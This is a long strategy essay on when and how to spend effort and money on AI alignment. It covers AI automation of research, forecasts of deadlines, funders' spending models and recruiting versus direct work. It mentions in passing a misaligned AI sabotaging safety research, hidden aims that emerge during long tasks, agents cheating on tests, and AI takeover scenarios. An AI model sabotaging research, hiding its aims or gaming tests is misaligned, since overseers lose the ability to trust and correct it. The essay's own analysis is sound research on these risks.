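A company that gives its alignment researchers more chips has to take them from something else. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says that essentially all the leading companies have the same safety plan for superintelligence, which is to move a large part of their AI labour from making AI more capable to protecting people from it once AI begins to automate AI research. They will have to do this just when making AI more capable has become faster and more profitable than ever, and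 any company that does it may fall behind the rest.

### Which research will AI speed up first?

If AI automates capabilities research first, the deadline may arrive before AI has helped much with alignment. One forecaster, after about a week's work on the question, scored ten research areas on how easily AI could speed them up. The scores average the forecaster's judgement with ratings from several AI models.

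| Research area | Aim | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that let models act as agents | Capabilities | 7.4 |
| Cheaper training and running of models | Capabilities | 7.1 |
| Creating and selecting training data | Capabilities | 6.2 |
| Further training of finished models | Capabilities | 6.2 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety | 5.9 |
| AI control | Safety | 5.8 |
| Interpretability | Safety | 5.5 |
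| Better methods for initial training | Capabilities | 5.4 |
| Supervising AI on tasks people can't judge | Safety | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.0 |

The average score is 6.4 for capabilities and 5.2 for safety. Two of the seven factors behind the scores have most of the weight, and they nearly cancel out. Capabilities researchers can measure their success much more easily (7.5 against 3.4), but safety research depends less on scarce chips, so it gains more from extra labour (8.1 against 4.5). Most of the remaining gap exists because safety research needs more original insight, is more exposed to sabotage by a misaligned AI, and makes less money. The two averages would be equal only if the scarcity of chips counted more than twice as much as the forecaster assumed, which is possible but would be a large change.

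People disagree about whether capabilities or alignment research will slow more as AI takes on longer tasks. One reader of the forecast argued that capabilities research will. When a model can do most tasks that take a week, measuring whether the next model is better also takes a long time, whereas many useful safety experiments stay short. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because some of the harder alignment failures may appear only when AI works for days at a time, while feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Both could be right about different problems. Testing whether a model refuses a harmful request takes seconds, but a hidden aim may appear only after days of work.

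The lowest-scoring areas are also those where mistakes are hardest to see. Automation may therefore come first to the alignment problems that people already understand fairly well, as it did in the Anthropic experiments, and last to alignment theory.

### How long will AI researchers have?

A twentyfold increase in labour from AI adds much less if it arrives only a month before the deadline. The time available may be short because the same AI will probably speed up capabilities research too. Forethought, a research group, estimates about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year.

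People may also have to wait before they can safely rely on the AI's results. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI helps show that the next is safe, and people hand over more of the research each time. If a new generation arrives every few weeks, people have less time to judge each handover, and an error at one stage can make the evidence for all later stages unreliable.

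Someone unsure whether automation will come in time should average the shares, as with uncertain growth rates. If there is an even chance that AI does a full year of twentyfold work before the deadline, and it otherwise does nothing useful, today's month is 0.55% of the total on average. About four fifths of that comes from the case in which AI does nothing useful. An ordinary month of alignment research is therefore partly insurance against automation failing or coming too late.

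### Work that AI can use and work it will redo

AI will probably redo most early work on finding better training methods for faults that already have good tests. In the second Anthropic study, a person's idea cost up to $1,200, at $150 an hour. Five agents, at about $4 an hour each, took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best of these ideas, for a total of about $130 plus the cost of the chips they used. The agents did about as well in 30 runs without a human idea to start from as in 30 runs with one.

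The agents still depended on earlier human work. They read a survey of published research before proposing anything, and most of their methods followed well-known papers. For one fault, the tendency to agree with users, 98% of their methods followed the approach of a single 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues withheld the survey from agents working on this fault, the best score fell from 29% to 21%. This compares only one run with the survey and one without. The agents had also probably seen much of the literature in training, so the drop may understate how much they depended on it. Published results seem to have helped the agents, even though an additional idea from an experienced researcher did not.

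Good tests look like the most useful thing people can leave to AI researchers. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment is shifting from coming up with ideas and trying them to designing tests that agents can improve their scores on without cheating. An agent can't work on a fault until somebody builds a test for it. A single test isn't enough either, because when the agents had only one, their methods didn't carry over to new situations.

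However, tests become too easy as models improve, so somebody has to adapt them to each new model, and AI may take over that work as well. The lessons people learn from building tests, such as which faults are worth testing for and how agents are likely to cheat, may stay useful for longer.

Some of the most useful material for AI researchers is a by-product of ordinary research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest taking the notes, code and meeting records of finished projects and testing whether an agent can carry on the work as well as people did. The answers already exist, so this tests judgement that is otherwise hard to score. Researchers usually publish only what worked, so a team that also records its failures can help later agents with almost no extra work.

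The case for theory is less obvious. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people should still work on subjects such as agent foundations, even if they would need decades to get practical results alone. AI could continue their work, and people can direct it better in a subject they already partly understand. Theory is also forecast to be among the last areas AI speeds up, so AI would take longer to replace what people do now. But the argument holds only if AI becomes good at theory before the deadline, because an unfinished theory may be useless.

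Early experiments can also be practice. One safety researcher argues that the field learns little from the results, because today's models are poor stand-ins for dangerous ones, but does learn who is good at what and how to run such experiments quickly. A critic replied that people do change their minds because of these results. If the results are wrong, the field could start crunch time with false beliefs and lose time correcting them.

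How much of this preparation is worth doing depends on how likely automation is to work. If AI is certain to do its year of twentyfold work, a month of the whole field's time is better spent on preparation than on ordinary research when the preparation raises AI output by more than about 0.26%. If the chance is only 50%, the threshold rises to about 1.4%, because the preparation is wasted half the time and ordinary research is worth much more when automation fails.

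## Should effort go to research now, to growth, or be saved for later?

People deciding how to prepare for automation also have to guess the deadline, because the choice between doing research, recruiting others and saving money depends heavily on it.

### Averaging over possible deadlines

Suppose a field doubles every year, and the deadline is equally likely to be 2 or 10 years away. A one-month speed-up from early research shrinks to a quarter of a month after two years and to about a thousandth of a month after ten. The average of the two outcomes is about 12.5% of a month, or nearly four days. Averaging the deadlines first gives six years, when only 1.6% of the month, or about 11 hours, is left. This underestimates the average speed-up by a factor of eight.

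The error is always in this direction because the surviving fraction falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Moving a deadline from six years to two raises the surviving fraction much more than moving it from six to ten lowers it.

Real forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates, which makes the error worse. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) breaks down a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, of when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The chances are 28% for the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. If the arrival of such AI is the deadline, and we assign the four periods dates 1, 4, 8 and 20 years away, the average is 7.5 years.

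| Growth per year | Left of a month at the average date | Average over the four dates | Part of that average due to the current term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 7 days | 13 days | 54% |
| 70% | 14 hours | 6 days | 79% |
| 100% | 4 hours | 5 days | 86% |

At 70% growth, nearly four fifths of the early month's expected value comes from a period with a 28% chance of containing the deadline. Research that attracts nobody else to the field therefore gets most of its value from short deadlines, even if longer ones are more likely. The 28% comes from a forecast made before November, when Lifland and colleagues sharply shortened theirs.

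### Short deadlines or long ones?

Ord's own forecast is much broader. The median date for AI that could take over the world if misaligned is 2038, and the 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Ord puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five. Even on this forecast, those five years account for roughly 60% of an early month's expected value at 21% growth, and roughly 90% at 70% growth.

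The same forecast has nearly the opposite effect on slower projects. Ord reckons that a book takes about five years from the first plan to a real influence on readers. A one in five chance of being too late reduces its expected value by only a fifth. Some options, such as founding a research field, finishing a PhD or training students, take five to ten years to produce results. Ord guesses that when such an option is someone's best, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that it comes too late.

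Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for an early date, while people who already work on AI risk may be betting on one too heavily. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has advantages, such as being more concrete and more neglected, but he still wanted a balanced portfolio.

Neglect is a weaker reason than it sounds, because a small field doesn't by itself make early work more valuable than later work.

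Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) raises a different objection to focusing on early dates. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows would be good, and how good it would be may depend on when advanced AI arrives. Two Forethought researchers compared worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each world, they estimated four probabilities and multiplied them together: that an extreme concentration of power is avoided, that other catastrophes are avoided, that good enough values prevail, and that people are not later led astray.

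Two researchers estimated how the value of a future without takeover depends on when automation comes. One rated it 29% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, and the other 54% more valuable. Both rated 2045 below 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. They describe several of their inputs as guesses and say they could easily have ranked 2027 first on a different day.

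A difference of 29–54% is small compared with the effect of washing out. At 21% annual growth, 4.6 times as much of an early one-month speed-up remains after one year as after nine. If each doubling of total effort cuts the risk of takeover equally in both worlds, ordinary research done today is worth about three times as much in the 2027 world, even after counting the better future in 2035. Plans for such research should therefore give more weight to the 2027 world unless it is less than about a third as likely as the 2035 world.

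Forethought reaches a similar view of direct work, suggesting that experienced people who can start immediately should probably focus on the earlier date. For funders, it favours dates closer to 2035, because money is hard to use well without time to start organisations or train people, and a slower transition would leave more time to pay for AI researchers. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, may do best to plan for 2045, when humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover.

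### Nearsightedness

Planning for powerful AI to arrive late, say in 2035, is also difficult because different companies may be in the lead by then and the technology may have changed. Nine years before Ord wrote *Broad Timelines*, there were no large language models.

The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Ord calls this problem *nearsightedness* in the Global Priorities Project essay. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, only to learn that regulating AI research mattered more. Nearsightedness differs from washing out because it would reduce the value of early research even if the field never grew.

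Ord suggested that nearsightedness and related problems could cut the value of early research tenfold when the danger is 25 to 35 years away. If the loss builds up at a steady rate, it is about 6–9% a year, so research done five years before the deadline keeps 63–72% of its value. A 9% yearly loss still reduces the value of an early month as much as raising the field's growth rate from 21% to 33% a year would.

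The loss may not be steady, though. A method for inspecting today's models could stay useful for years, then lose nearly all its value when companies switch to a new kind of model.

In 2014, Ord advised focusing more on growth and on choosing a direction over the next decade, and leaving more of the research on specific risks for later decades. That first decade is over, so anyone who accepts his advice and expects AI to be dangerous within a few years should now be moving people into research on specific risks.

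### How fast should funders spend?

Funders can save their money until they have a clearer view. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate how much funders should save. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means roughly AI that is as capable as people.

Their model has a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder can invest it, spend it on research, or spend it on influence over the companies and governments that develop AI. With their preferred numbers, the two stocks change each year as follows:

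change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research

change in influence = c × (influence spending)^0.2 × influence^0.3 − 0.25 × influence

The exponents on spending mean that doubling a year's budget buys only 23% more new research, or 15% more new influence. The factor c falls as more groups compete for AI developers' attention. Without new spending, influence halves in 2.8 years and research halves in 23 years.

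Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparation increases, the chance of success rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over possible dates of AGI. The next table gives the approximate share of the funder's capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
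|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5% |

With a median AGI date of 2030, savings have little time to grow, and money left over after AGI has no value. If the problem is hard and AGI is distant, the funder does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. In most cases, their best schedule gave a chance of success 5–15% higher, in relative terms, than spending only the investment returns. For a chance of about 32%, which was typical in the model, that is a gain of 2–5 percentage points. In the model, this is about as useful as having 10–35% more money.

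The highest rates depend on treating uncertain guesses as known. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook sometimes spent only five minutes setting one. When Cook later let nearly all of them vary at random, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year. When the rate could change after 2030, the best rates were about 8% until then and 6% afterwards.

At least one input also seems to contain a mistake. They guessed that 1–30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, then 28 years away, but they spread the loss over 38 years. Over 28 years, the guess implies that research loses 4–15% of its value a year, instead of the 3% in the model. A faster loss would probably favour doing more of the research later.

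### Why a simpler model spends more slowly

An earlier, simpler model, built by a forum writer to test whether short timelines justify faster spending, gives lower spending rates. If the median AGI date is 2050, the best rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade. If it is a century away, the best rate is zero for the first 50 years.

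One reason is that money left over after AGI has value in this model, and funders give up that value when they spend the money earlier. In a draft where leftover money had no value, the best schedule was to spend a much larger share each decade, and sometimes everything at once.

The other reason is the assumption that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so waiting does little harm. Cook and Corlouer instead assume that large yearly budgets are wasteful. With their exponent of 0.3 on yearly spending, a sum spread over ten years buys about five times as much research as the same sum spent in one year. AI safety grantmakers have struggled to investigate enough good proposals, which supports Cook and Corlouer's assumption.

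The best plan also depends heavily on the rate of growth. When a reader asked about people instead of money, the writer suggested a 20% yearly return on efforts to build up the workforce, starting from 1% of the workforce needed. Under those assumptions, the best plan was to do nothing but recruit until 2050, but few investments or movements grow by 20% a year for decades.

Cook and Corlouer built a second model for this choice. In it, a community's *capacity*, which includes its people, skills, trust and money, initially grows by 40% a year, slowing to 20%. Direct work, such as applying safety methods to current systems, loses half its value in about 1.4 years. With a median date of 2040 or 2050, the community should initially devote at most about 3% of its capacity a year to direct work. With a median of 2030, it should devote 5–10%. These figures are low almost entirely because capacity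 grows quickly and direct work loses value quickly. They would be much higher for research that stays useful for decades.

### Dividing people between recruiting and direct work

*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021) models a movement that can put both people and money into recruiting or direct work, and that loses a fixed share of its members each year. In the long run, the number of members and the share who recruit become constant, while the movement's money keeps growing.

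The limit on size comes from assuming that recruiting gets harder quickly enough that new members eventually only replace those who leave. If 10% of members leave each year, a movement of 10,000 needs 1,000 recruits a year to stay the same size, and a movement of 100,000 needs 10,000. Sempere replied to a reader that the movement could grow forever if extra money could always bring in more people.

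The result also applies only to a *patient* movement, for which:

δ < r − γη

Here δ is the yearly discount rate, including the risk that a catastrophe makes later work useless, r is the return on investments, γ is the growth of workers' productivity, and η describes how quickly extra work loses value. Suppose investments return 7%, productivity grows by 2%, and returns to work are logarithmic (η = 1). The movement is then patient if δ is below 5%. An even chance of reaching the deadline within ten years already contributes about 7% a year to δ, so on these numbers the alignment field is not patient. Calculating where a movement ends up in the very long run is also of little use for deciding what it should do in the next five years.

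Readers raised two objections that further weaken the case for waiting. The first was that movements lose money as well as people, because donors lose interest or change their values. Trammell agreed that this lowers the effective return on savings. The second was that successful direct work attracts recruits, which the model leaves out. Another reader added that people are more likely to join AI safety if it seems to be making real headway. This is the same seeding effect that can make the benefit of an early month of research last.

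### Many funders, and research they don't pay for

A commenter on Cook and Corlouer's model objected that it assumes a single funder. Real donors control only part of the money, and each may respond to what the others do. A donor who knows that another will pay for urgent projects may prefer to save, and both can end up waiting.

Cook and Corlouer considered their model's biggest weakness to be that it doesn't explicitly include research from outside the community. This omission matters more now, since papers with no identified link to the established field account for about 85% of the growth in safety papers. If other people will do far more research by 2040, extra money is less useful for that date, which strengthens the argument for preparing for earlier ones.

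The objection can be put into numbers for a small donor who doesn't affect what others do. On the exponent of 0.3, an extra dollar buys less when the field's total yearly spending is higher. If total spending grows by a fraction h each year and savings earn a return r, then a dollar saved for one year, compared with a dollar spent today, buys:

relative value of waiting = (1 + r) / (1 + h)^0.7

If new AI fortunes make safety funding grow by 27–46% a year, as in the earlier projections, and savings earn 8.5%, waiting a year loses 8–17% of the money's value. The donor may also lose all of it if the deadline arrives first. Savings would have to earn 18–30% a year to break even. Waiting could also mean better-aimed research, and a gain of 9% a year from reduced nearsightedness would cancel the 8% loss at the lower growth rate, but only part of the 17% loss at the higher one.

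Shares in AI companies have sometimes returned far more than 30%, as Anthropic's have this year. But Forethought notes that such investments are most valuable if timelines are short, and it expects that in that case the safety community won't have time to spend most of its money well.

*Movement building and investing to give later* gives another condition for saving. If money can create new supporters now but not later, investing it means losing supporters that even a larger fund couldn't recruit later.

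### What has changed since 2022

Several of Cook and Corlouer's inputs are now badly out of date. They estimated that at least $4 billion was committed to AI safety by assuming it received 15% of all the money in the effective altruism community. More than half of that money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after they published. They also expected the community's money to grow by 20% a year at first, slowing to 8.5%. Instead, the community lost Bankman-Fried's fortune, and AI safety funding later more than tripled between 2025 and 2026.

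It is also no longer clear that funders spend too slowly. They expected to give $1.78 billion in 2026, which is 35% of a $5 billion fund but only 5% of a $36 billion one. Counting a third of the Anthropic founders' pledge would alone bring the fund to about $37 billion. So whether current spending is near the top or bottom of the recommended range depends mostly on how much of that pledge will go to AI safety.

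In 2022, a median AGI date of 2030 was eight years away; eight years from now is late 2034. Ord's median of 2038 falls between the first two columns of the earlier table, while many current forecasts are earlier than any column. Taken at face value, the model implies that someone with a median of 2030 should now spend even more than 25–35% a year.

The prospect of hiring AI researchers is a reason to save some money for later. A year of AI labour equal to 20 times the human field could cost about $2.8 billion at the earlier price, and nobody can buy it until the systems are good enough. Cook and Corlouer included a possible warning period, or "fire alarm", just before AGI. With six months' warning and a tenth of the money available to spend, the chance of success rose by 36%.

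That figure isn't reliable, however. Trammell noticed that the value the model gives to spending during the alarm depends on whether money is counted in millions or billions. An exponent of 0.05 was meant to represent worse returns than 0.3, but for half a unit of money the lower exponent gives a higher value (0.97 rather than 0.81). The main results assume no alarm, so the mistake doesn't affect them. When Cook later discussed the problem, he hadn't calculated corrected results, but he guessed that capital most likely won't be useful after AGI, which favours giving faster.

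It still seems reasonable for a large funder to keep a modest reserve to pay for AI labour later. Small donors have less reason to keep one, since the largest funders could probably pay for that labour themselves.

### When does an hour of growth beat an hour of research?

An hour spent on recruiting or training is an hour not spent on research. Suppose it adds h hours of later research before the deadline, each u times as useful as an hour of research today. The hour spent on growth is the better choice if:

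u × h > 1

If the deadline is known, the field's growth rate doesn't affect the choice between doing an hour of research today and recruiting someone to do research later. Faster growth increases the total research done by the deadline, so today's hour and an hour of the recruit's later work both become smaller shares of that total, by the same proportion.

Cotton-Barratt points out that movement building can't always be better than direct work. Under the rule, this is because recruiting on the last day before the deadline adds no research. The field has to stop investing in growth at some point, and the rule can help find that point.

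Suppose that training a newcomer takes half a year of an experienced researcher's time. As in Hazem's model, the newcomer produces 30% of the average researcher's output for two years and 100% after that. The newcomer will have done 0.3 researcher-years of work if the deadline is one year away, 1.6 if it is three years away and 5.6 if it is seven.

These figures hold only if the field wouldn't otherwise have had the newcomer or someone just as good. The next table shows how many hours of research each hour of training adds, depending on how likely this condition is to be met.

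| Chance that the newcomer is a real addition | 1 year left | 3 years left | 7 years left | Time needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 2.4 years |
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 years |

With one year left, the experienced researcher should do research, even if the newcomer would never have joined otherwise. With seven years left, training is clearly better in every row, and the newcomer may also have time to train others. With three years left, the answer depends on whether the field would have gained a researcher anyway. The 25% row matches the earlier example, in which only a quarter of job placements added to the field.

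The close cases can change if the newcomer's work is more or less useful than research today. In the 25% row, training a newcomer when three years are left breaks even if their work is 25% more useful, perhaps because people understand the problem better by then. If AI automation instead makes the newcomer's work half as useful during the last two years, the return in the 50% row falls from 1.6 hours to 0.95.

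When the deadline is uncertain, the growth rate matters again. An hour of work cuts risk more if the deadline comes early, because total effort is smaller then. Each possible deadline should therefore be weighted by its probability divided by total effort at that date.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be one, three or seven years away, and the newcomer has a 50% chance of being a real addition. A simple average of the three returns is 2.5 hours for each hour of training. With the correct weights, the return is 1.6 hours if the field grows by 21% a year, but 0.8 if it grows by 70%. Training is therefore worth doing in the slower-growing field but not in the faster one, where much of the value of any work comes from the chance that the deadline is a year away. At 70% growth, training is worth doing only if the newcomer has at least a 64% chance of being a real addition, so mentors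 in a fast-growing field should look for people the field would otherwise miss.
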